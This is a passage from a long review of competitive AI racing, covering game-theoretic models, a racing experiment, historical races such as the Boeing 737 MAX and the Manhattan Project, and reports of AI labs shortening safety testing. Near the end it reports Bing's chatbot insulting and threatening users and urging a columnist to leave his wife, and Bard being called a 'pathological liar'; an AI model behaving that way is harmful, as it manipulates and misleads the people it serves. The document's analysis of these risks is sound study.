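The region grows with the size of the disaster, D, because a larger D makes more of the countries' deployments bad bets. The larger danger doesn't cause any of those deployments; in the example, the countries deploy at 0.1 in both cases.

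The result depends on Tan's assumption that if a country waits, its rival will deploy instead with the same chance of disaster, so waiting does not reduce the risk. The model compares leading with following and leaves out the case where nobody deploys. It therefore covers the half of the two-builder game in which the rival is certain to build and a second builder adds no risk. Tan defends this by saying he is modeling a race already under way, in which a country has to assume its opponent will accelerate.

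He contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival fears retaliation. The harm from a nuclear war then counts only against striking, so greater harm makes a country less willing to strike.

Tan also expects that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of extinction, won't slow the race, since the winner would still take everything. In the two-builder game, however, a warning shot could stop the race. If the second builder raises the risk to 15%, an accident that convinced both builders that D was 10 rather than 5 would end the race. If the second builder adds no risk, the accident would only make it possible for them to stop together.

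In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a model from the research organisation RAND that they call mathematically neutral. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to develop it gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

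Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before counting the danger. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game and can both stay at the normal pace. When A = 1, B = 0.2 and x = 0.25, the dividing line is c = 0.2.

Tan contrasts his finding with this one, but the shared danger cancels out in both models. When a country's rival accelerates, the country suffers the harm c whatever it does, so accelerating is better however large c is. Cooperation is possible in RAND's model only because both countries can start at the normal pace, where the first to accelerate brings the danger on itself. Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. The two-builder game shows that changing this assumption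 can make mutual acceleration unstable.

In a longer version of the RAND model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose each country commits to one pace and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round. With the numbers above, both can stay at the normal pace only if c is greater than 0.2 plus nine times the extra income a country earns per round by accelerating alone. An extra 0.05 per round raises the required danger from 0.2 to 0.65. When AGI is far off, the profits from going faster in the meantime can matter more than AGI itself. If the normal pace earns more in the meantime, a distant AGI makes cooperation easier.

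### When a leader can make itself safer

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, a large enough risk does keep two firms from racing forever. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety knowledge advances on its own at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. When the more capable firm gets ahead of what is safe, both firms face a risk of disaster, and that risk never falls as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

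Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as it really is. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get if they race together instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a single firm gets from its own racing. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race and can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 1, a firm does better to slow down in some situations even if its rival never will, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

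This happens because the danger depends on how far the leader has gone beyond what is safe. A leader that slows to the pace of safety removes the danger for as long as its rival is behind, whereas Tan's countries gain no safety by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard of 0.9 and a rival that always races. A leader that keeps to a safe pace until its rival catches up, and then races, gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing all along. Above the upper cutoff, the safe period is worth more than the lead it gives up. If the two firms are exactly level, though, neither can remove the danger by slowing down, because the other immediately becomes the leader.

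In the model, a larger danger makes it easier for firms to hold back if it means that the risk climbs faster once they go beyond what is safe. But if it means that they have already gone far beyond that point, the leader may race forever, even though it would have held back earlier, because its existing systems stay dangerous during a pause and it would lose too much growth waiting for safety to catch up. A shared danger is therefore more likely to restrain firms that take it seriously early.

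Restraint is also harder if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. Below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain a safe pace however short the delay is, and above the upper cutoff they can sustain one however long it is. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain one only if the delay is short enough.

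The longest tolerable delay depends heavily on the danger. With the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3, and a hazard that is constant once firms pass the safety threshold, lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts this delay to about a seventh. Firms that think the technology is less dangerous need to see more of each other's work before they will hold back. In the basic model, by contrast, seeing each other's progress usually makes the race more dangerous.

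The firms in this model care only about profits, so the danger restrains them only by threatening their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that holding back would be easier for firms that also cared about the wider damage.

### More competitors and a larger prize

Firms may also race when they expect AGI to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for firms below a critical market size, and that above this size they race even though the expected value is negative. The prisoner's dilemma between 3.4 and 6.6 in the two-builder game is similar, because each builder loses by racing but would lose more by letting its rival race alone.

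In this model, resources are scarce, so whatever a firm spends on speed it can't spend on safety. The shift towards speed in a divided industry therefore makes a disaster more likely once AGI arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the critical size the market is on.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to work out how much of a race comes from the prize and how much from the shared danger. His scenario follows three laboratories from the point when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. When they race, they devote 50%, and the transition takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe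 along the way. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

Gan measures the pressure to race by how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a laboratory accepted it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. For a racing laboratory, the required reduction is

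Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's value. With his numbers this comes to 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25% is the cost of getting paid later. Another 0.50% arises because each laboratory ignores the harm that its speed may do to the other two. The remaining 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule only the 0.25% would remain, since a delay that applies to everyone doesn't change who wins.

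These parts don't translate directly into shares of the risk. If the contest were removed first, so that the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each laboratory instead began by counting the harm to the others as well, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the total improvement. Each force strengthens the other, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first. Gan's average over the two orders is 65%, and it drops to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

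The prize plays a large role partly because of how Gan set up the model. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing laboratories would devote 50% of their computing power to capability, and set κ so that they would choose to do so. At a 75% risk, the other forces explain little of that choice, so the contest had to explain the rest. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, the laboratories would devote more than 50% to capability even with no prize. This threshold matters because the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, according to surveys that Gan cites, although Gan's figure is for an unrestrained race and should be higher than a general estimate.

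Laboratories in this model hold back only slightly because of the danger, even though each one's own research adds to it. If one laboratory alone adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Holding back alone achieves more here than in Tan's model, where it achieves nothing, but less than in Fudenberg and Koh's, where a leader can remove the danger for a while by itself.

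In Gan's model, delay helps only because he assumes that safety research makes steady progress. With his numbers, a year of research removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. If research achieved nothing, a slower transition would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories down. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk of the race only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing faster. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

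Adding competitors raises the chance of catastrophe here too, from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. Each new laboratory brings its own computers, unlike the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, so the two results rest on different assumptions about resources. Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability finding immediately. None could get ahead, and each would know that its own research was moving everyone closer to the danger. He adds that in practice laboratories publish late and incompletely, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

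### When rivals disagree about the danger

Most of these results assume that the rivals agree about the danger. Rivals who disagree about D or about the chance of disaster are in effect playing games with different payoffs. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption of agreement among their model's limitations, and it matters a great deal for AI because estimates of the danger differ widely.

Suppose that in the two-builder game one builder believes D is 5, the other believes it is 10, and the risk rises to 15% if both build. The less worried builder then builds whatever its rival does, and the more worried one stays out. The less worried builder has decided for both, as in the unilateralist's curse. The more worried builder's payoff, by its own estimate, falls from 0 to −0.82.

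If the second builder adds no risk, the worried one joins, because −0.46 is better than −0.82. Both are then racing, and an outside observer couldn't tell that one of them would rather nobody had built, which is a good reason to take Grace's distinction between behavior and incentives seriously. It also means that evidence about the danger may do little to slow a builder that is already convinced, so the one to persuade is its less worried rival.

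They could also agree about how bad a disaster would be and differ only about its probability. Suppose both put D at 50. One believes the original figures, 10% for a lone builder and 15% for two, and won't build in any circumstances. The other thinks the risks are a tenth as large, 1% and 1.5%. It values building alone at 0.49, staying out while its rival builds at −0.30, and racing at −0.16, so it sees a prisoner's dilemma and builds.

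A builder's opinion of its rival can matter more than its opinion of the technology. In Tan's model, a country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an additional reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D times the difference between the two countries' chances of aligning AGI. In the earlier example, D was 9 and deployment cost 0.09. A country that put its own chance of aligning AGI at 90% and its rival's at 89% would have a premium of 0.09. That covers the whole cost, so the country would deploy even for a prize worth almost nothing.

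The premium grows with D, so in this case a larger danger makes a country more willing to deploy. If the country instead thought its rival was more careful than itself, it would become more willing to wait as D grew. Tan gives the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as examples of people who think their rivals are less careful than they are.

Two rival countries that agree about everything else can still choose differently because one is ahead in the race. Roussel and colleagues give the leader and the laggard different thresholds for how bad a catastrophe has to be before they choose safety over racing. Both race if the catastrophe is below both thresholds, and both hold back if it is above both. If it falls between the two, one holds back while the other races.

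Rivals also have to believe that the other side will respond sensibly to the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh define trust as a firm's confidence that its rival is rational. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks roughly with the square of the odds that a rival is irrational. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or may race until disaster strikes. With low trust, they always race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational.

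## Evidence from experiments and from other races

Nobody can rerun the AI race without the rivals to see how much safer it would have been, so most evidence on whether people behave as the models assume comes from elsewhere. Researchers have had strangers compete in an imaginary race and have measured the work of scientists in a real one. Histories of industrial and military races also provide evidence, but they make it harder to separate the effects of competition from everything else that went wrong.

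### An AI race for small stakes

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on an online game in which pairs of strangers played rival technology companies. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

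Each round also paid a few points, which depended on both choices:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Playing Unsafe always paid more in the round itself, but a player who won or tied the race could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe a third of the time had a 20% chance of losing everything.

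Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the two riskier groups, players would have been much better off if both had always chosen Safe.

Players still chose Unsafe 56% of the time in each of those groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in a preregistered plan that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and they had also predicted that a player's attitude to risk would affect these choices. The data supported neither prediction. To measure attitudes to risk, they had asked each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Players who picked bolder gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe in the race.

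### What the players responded to

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one version of the main analysis, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%.

The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives a weaker result. It allows for some pairs playing more aggressively than others throughout, whatever happened in the last round. Among players whose own last move was Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe next by 1.3, compared with 1.9 in the corresponding version of the main analysis. The 1.3 figure falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

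The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is also weak. It is clearest after rounds in which both players chose Safe. The fullest analysis implies that, after such a round, a player who would choose Unsafe 50% of the time when level would choose it 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first move of the game. After rounds in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, players who are ahead are instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

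Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they call them exploratory. They also warn that their analysis doesn't show that a move in one round caused the move in the next.

Earlier models by Han and colleagues included developers who start safely and then copy their rival. The experiment suggests adding developers who start with Unsafe and then copy. In a new model with both types, players who start with Unsafe tend to do best when the maximum risk is 60%, and those who start with Safe do best when it is 90%. The model best fits the choices made in the experiment when its simulated players often change strategy at random and only weakly prefer strategies that earn more.

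The experiment has two other limits. Every player had a rival, so it can't show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. Also, only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, while a loser kept its earnings. At 90% risk, a player could do better by staying half a step behind and letting the rival take the risk. In a race for a poison banana, the loser can be harmed too.

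### What a game can show about companies

The players could win a bonus of at most £5 across the whole study, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a real company would cut corners. Someone might gamble £2 for fun but be very careful with a company, and an executive who expects to win a fortune may take risks that a player wouldn't take for £2.

The players also had more information than companies do. After every round, they saw what their rival had chosen, how far it had gone and how much risk it had built up. A laboratory can see when a rival releases a model, but it usually can't see which tests the rival skipped. A company's engineers, directors and regulators can also object to its decisions. The players may have played more aggressively because they were told they were competing for "technological supremacy".

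The game can test whether people need a strong motive to take risks in a race. These players had no history with each other and no reason to fear what a winner would do with the technology. Most of their moves were still Unsafe, even in groups where mutual caution would have earned them much more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners because of enmity. The game suggests that a modest prize and a rival may be enough, although confirming this would require a version without a rival.

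### Rushed work in structural biology

Competition between professional scientists provides stronger evidence. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined whether structural biologists do worse work when they expect others to be working on the same protein. They looked at 20,434 proteins whose structures were new to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive they also used in their study of scientists who came second.

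They first needed to estimate how promising each project had looked when it began. They couldn't judge this from citations alone, because a paper may get more citations for being well done. So they predicted each structure's citations from what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of this prediction with projects at the 10th.

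They measured competition by counting races between teams, as in their earlier study, and speed by the time between the X-ray measurements and the upload. That time leaves out the months a team may spend growing a crystal, so they treat their results on speed with more caution.

Quality is usually the hardest thing to measure in science, but the archive scores every structure. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores:

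- how fine the detail in the X-ray data is
- how well the proposed structure fits data that the scientists set aside while building it
- how many of the angles in the protein's backbone are implausible

The more promising projects had about a 10% chance of ending in a race, compared with 6% for the less promising ones. Scientists finished the more promising projects about two and a half months faster, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

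When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the protein, which is a good predictor of difficulty, the drop in quality shrank by only a tenth, so it probably isn't mainly because promising proteins are harder to work on. It also doesn't seem to be only because careless scientists are drawn to promising projects. Among projects led by the same scientist, the promising ones were still about half a standard deviation worse.

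### Scientists with less reason to hurry

Some of the archive's structures came from structural-genomics groups, large projects set up to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups had much less to gain from publishing first. Only 19% of their structures led to a journal article, compared with 83% of those from other laboratories.

Ordinary laboratories and structural-genomics groups did work of about the same quality on unpromising proteins. As proteins became more promising, quality fell by about 0.65 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories but only 0.26 in structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. Structural-genomics groups also spent longer on promising proteins, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them.

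This comparison works only if promising proteins are equally difficult for both kinds of laboratory. If they are, difficulty explains at most the 0.26. Competition may also explain some of that, since the structural-genomics groups published some of their work and may have cared a little about being first. Hill and Stein therefore think 0.4 is probably too low.

They also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having some preliminary results, and randomly told them either that another team was almost certainly doing similar work or that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, and the others said 17. Expecting a rival reduced a score for checks before submission by only 3.4%, though the effect was 5% to 10% for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. So the scientists expected to save about a third of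 the time without dropping many checks. Perhaps they would have worked longer hours or put other projects aside.

Other scientists gave similar answers. Hill and Stein received 8,237 responses from researchers in structural biology and other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology. Competition reduced the score for checks in 10 of the 11 groups. But Hill and Stein had contacted nearly 100,000 people, and those who worried about rivals may have been more likely to reply.

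### Who paid for the rush

The scientists who rushed got the credit for being first, and others had to work with the poor structures. A rough structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein requires a more detailed one. About 35% of structures from ordinary laboratories weren't detailed enough by one common standard, and 45% failed a standard for how well the structure fits the data.

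Later work closed about three quarters of the gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, judging by the best available structure of each protein. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. It was also expensive, because a scientist usually can't sharpen an old structure and has to start again with a new crystal.

Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. The higher figure counts every repeat, including those that didn't improve on the original. Even the lower figure may include work that scientists would have done anyway as their equipment got better. But neither figure accounts for drugs that were delayed because nobody had a good enough structure.

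Structural biologists once had an informal way to avoid such races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone, so the team could finish its work without rushing. The custom broke down as more scientists entered the field and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in the summer of 2011, with one of its biggest customers about to buy from Airbus, it decided to put new engines on its existing 737.

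The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, the same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed after six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

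The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is a report on the crashes by the committee's Democratic majority staff. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors the report identified. One was pressure on production from competition with the A320neo. The others were faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did safety work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing's influence over the FAA.

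The race explains Boeing's timetable and much of its decision to update an old aircraft. It also helps to explain why Boeing wanted pilots to need as little retraining as possible, which made the MAX cheaper for airlines to adopt. Rick Larsen, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, said Boeing managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*.

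But a company in no hurry could also have relied on one sensor, or wrongly assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds. The race doesn't explain the regulator's failures either. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Stronger oversight might have caught the fault however hard Boeing was racing. The investigators denied that any "singular failure" had caused the crashes, as quoted in Levin's *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020).

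Airbus was in the same race, and faults in the A320neo caused no comparable crashes, so competition alone wasn't enough to make an aircraft dangerous. Airbus also had a head start, which fits the idea that companies take more risks when they are behind, but one pair of companies isn't enough to establish this.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project began because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and it stopped treating the work as urgent. The Allies didn't know this, so for over two years they raced against a rival that had largely dropped out.

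In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later recalled telling an officer that the Americans wouldn't need to use theirs, and the officer replying that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

Joseph Rotblat, who left the project at the end of that year, tried to explain in a 1985 essay why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason they gave him was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would harm their careers. Rotblat also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

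Fear of a German bomb explains why the Manhattan Project started and moved so fast, but other motives kept it going after that fear had gone. Germany had already surrendered by the first test, on 16 July 1945, but the organisers still hurried, partly so that President Truman would know the result when he met Stalin at Potsdam. Fallout from the test landed on people in New Mexico whom the army hadn't warned, though secrecy was at least as much to blame as haste.

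The physicists did take one extreme danger seriously. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. Hans Bethe and others did the calculations and concluded that it couldn't happen. People in a desperate race were willing to check for a shared hazard, but the check needed only a few physicists and delayed nothing, so it doesn't show that they would have accepted a year's delay.

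### Car crash ratings

Competition can also make products safer. In February 1997 Euro NCAP, a programme backed by European governments and motoring organisations, began publishing crash test results as star ratings. Carmakers complained that the standards were so severe that no car could get four stars for protecting its occupants. The Volvo S40 earned four stars that July. The Rover 100, a design from 1980, got one star, and Rover stopped making it within a year.

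The ratings reflected real differences in safety. Swedish researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall studied collisions between cars on Swedish roads and found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating. Ratings weren't the only reason cars improved, because European law also began to require new crash tests in 1998. But the stars gave carmakers a reason to exceed the legal minimum.

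Carmakers also concentrated on what the tests measured. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which the driver's-side front corner of the car hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings, and only one protected the passenger equally well.

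The Protein Data Bank publishes quality scores too, but they didn't stop structural biologists from rushing. Carmakers could sell more cars by earning another star because buyers wanted safe cars, whereas scientific journals cared more about which team was first than about its quality scores. Publishing a measure of safety makes a race safer only if the people who decide the winner care about that measure.

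### What carries over to AI

The trade of quality for speed is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Hill and Stein write that for their results to hold in another field, competitors must agree on which projects are valuable, lose something by coming second, and do better work when they have more time. AI laboratories agree that AGI would be valuable, and their founders certainly expected to lose by coming second.

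Whether more time improves safety work depends on the kind of work. A laboratory that tests for more weeks will usually find more faults. But aligning a superintelligence may require an idea that nobody has had, in which case a few extra months might achieve little. Hill and Stein make the same exception for research that depends on unpredictable breakthroughs, so their findings apply more directly to the testing that a laboratory skips before a release than to alignment.

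A drop of 0.4 standard deviations in the quality of protein structures can't be converted into a chance of catastrophe from AI. The drop was also an average across thousands of projects, while a single bad AI project might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Mistakes were also easier to recover from in the other races. Scientists could determine a protein's structure again if they got it wrong. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, though only after a second crash, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors. Car testers crash cars on purpose, with dummies in the seats, to learn from the results. AI developers can likewise learn from any accident that leaves them able to correct the system, and a small accident may warn of a larger one with the same cause. But if a superintelligence failed and killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

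The closest precedent for a danger like that is the question of whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists couldn't settle it by trial and error, so they had to calculate the answer before the first test. They could do this because they understood the relevant nuclear reactions well enough to know how much energy would escape. AI researchers have no comparable calculation to show whether a superintelligence would be safe to switch on.

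## What AI laboratories have done under competitive pressure

Showing that competition has made an AI company less careful requires evidence that a rival made a move, that the company cut its safety work, and that the rival's move led to the cut. Few cases have all three. Companies seldom publish when their tests began and ended, and the people who know have usually signed confidentiality agreements. The strongest evidence available is an admission by the company, followed by accounts from named employees and outside testers, and then from anonymous employees who talk to journalists. Independent graders cover more companies than any of these sources, but they don't assess why a company acted as it did.

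### Rushed launches in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, launched one in its Bing search engine the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

In long conversations, Bing's chatbot produced insults and threats, and it told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. The company said it hadn't fully envisaged people chatting with a search engine for entertainment, and that it could only improve the product by letting people use it. Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried Bard before its release called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled her team's judgement that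 it wasn't ready. Google replied that senior leaders had agreed on a limited, experimental launch with suitable warnings.

Both companies were plainly hurrying because of each other. But the chatbots mainly embarrassed their makers, and Microsoft could deal with the worst problems within days. These launches are therefore weak evidence of how a company would handle a risk of irreversible harm.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to get in ahead of Google. According to the Washington Post, the safety team had one week for its tests, and the company sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. A member of the team that tests for catastrophic risks told the Post that the team had completed the tests, but conceded that the schedule had been tight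 and that this wasn't the best way to work. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its staff. OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that the testers had to hurry, but disagree about whether this made the tests worse.

### From six months to a few days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the article, says the Financial Times had eight sources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless" and said the company should be getting more cautious.

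The sources also said OpenAI's motive was to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

Five days after the article, OpenAI released o3, one of the models in question. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and would probably have found greater abilities with more effort. METR's statement supports part of the article's anonymous account.

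Two models are still weak evidence of a trend. In 2022 OpenAI had to invent many of its tests for GPT-4, while the people testing o3 could reuse and automate earlier ones. OpenAI also had no close competitor in 2022 and several in 2025. The shorter testing time is consistent with a race, but a company without rivals would probably have become faster at testing too.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI hadn't carried out some tests it had promised. In these tests, a company trains a copy of a model to be good at something dangerous, such as designing a biological weapon, to find out the worst the model could do. OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. A year later, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company said it had run none on GPT-5.5. It explained that when it doesn't release a model's parameters, it thinks testing a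 version that doesn't refuse harmful requests is enough. It did run the retraining tests on a model whose parameters it published. So OpenAI may have skipped the tests for a technical reason rather than out of haste, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it had that reason before it faced a deadline.

The Future of Life Institute also asked companies for the longest period of continuous access any outside tester had to a model before its release. Two companies answered, and both chose "more than two weeks", where the next option was "more than three weeks". That is longer than the few days in the 2025 reports, but it covers only outside testers, so it isn't directly comparable to the six months for GPT-4.

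### Missing and late safety reports

A laboratory that releases a major model usually publishes a system card or model card, a document describing how it tested the model and what it found. In 2025 several cards came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the release had been experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety. On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and an xAI adviser replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

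When a report is late, people use the model before anyone outside the company can check the tests, even if the company did run them. Only the timing connects these cases to competition. All three companies were releasing models in quick succession, but none said a rival was the reason.

Frequent releases also make it harder to decide which models need a full report. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it, and that the summary in the model card didn't mention them. The company writes more detailed safety reports for models it considers new flagships, which included 3.0 Pro but not 3.1 Pro. A company that releases an improved version every few months can save a lot of work by not classifying most versions as new flagships.

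Even when a laboratory publishes a good safety report on time, as its critics ask, the report may soon be out of date. Zvi wrote in *AI #190*, in October 2026, that Google had released Gemini 4 Argon with "a robust safety report". He was still working through the documents when Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks later. In *AI #192*, he wrote that Carbon looked like a large leap over Argon and largely invalidated his review.

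### What employees and former employees say

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the week it launched GPT-4o. He had led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman answered that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. When the reports of shorter tests appeared the following year, Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* said they appeared to support Leike's complaint. Leike was working for Anthropic by then, but he had made the complaint as he left OpenAI, where he had seen the company's decisions from the inside.

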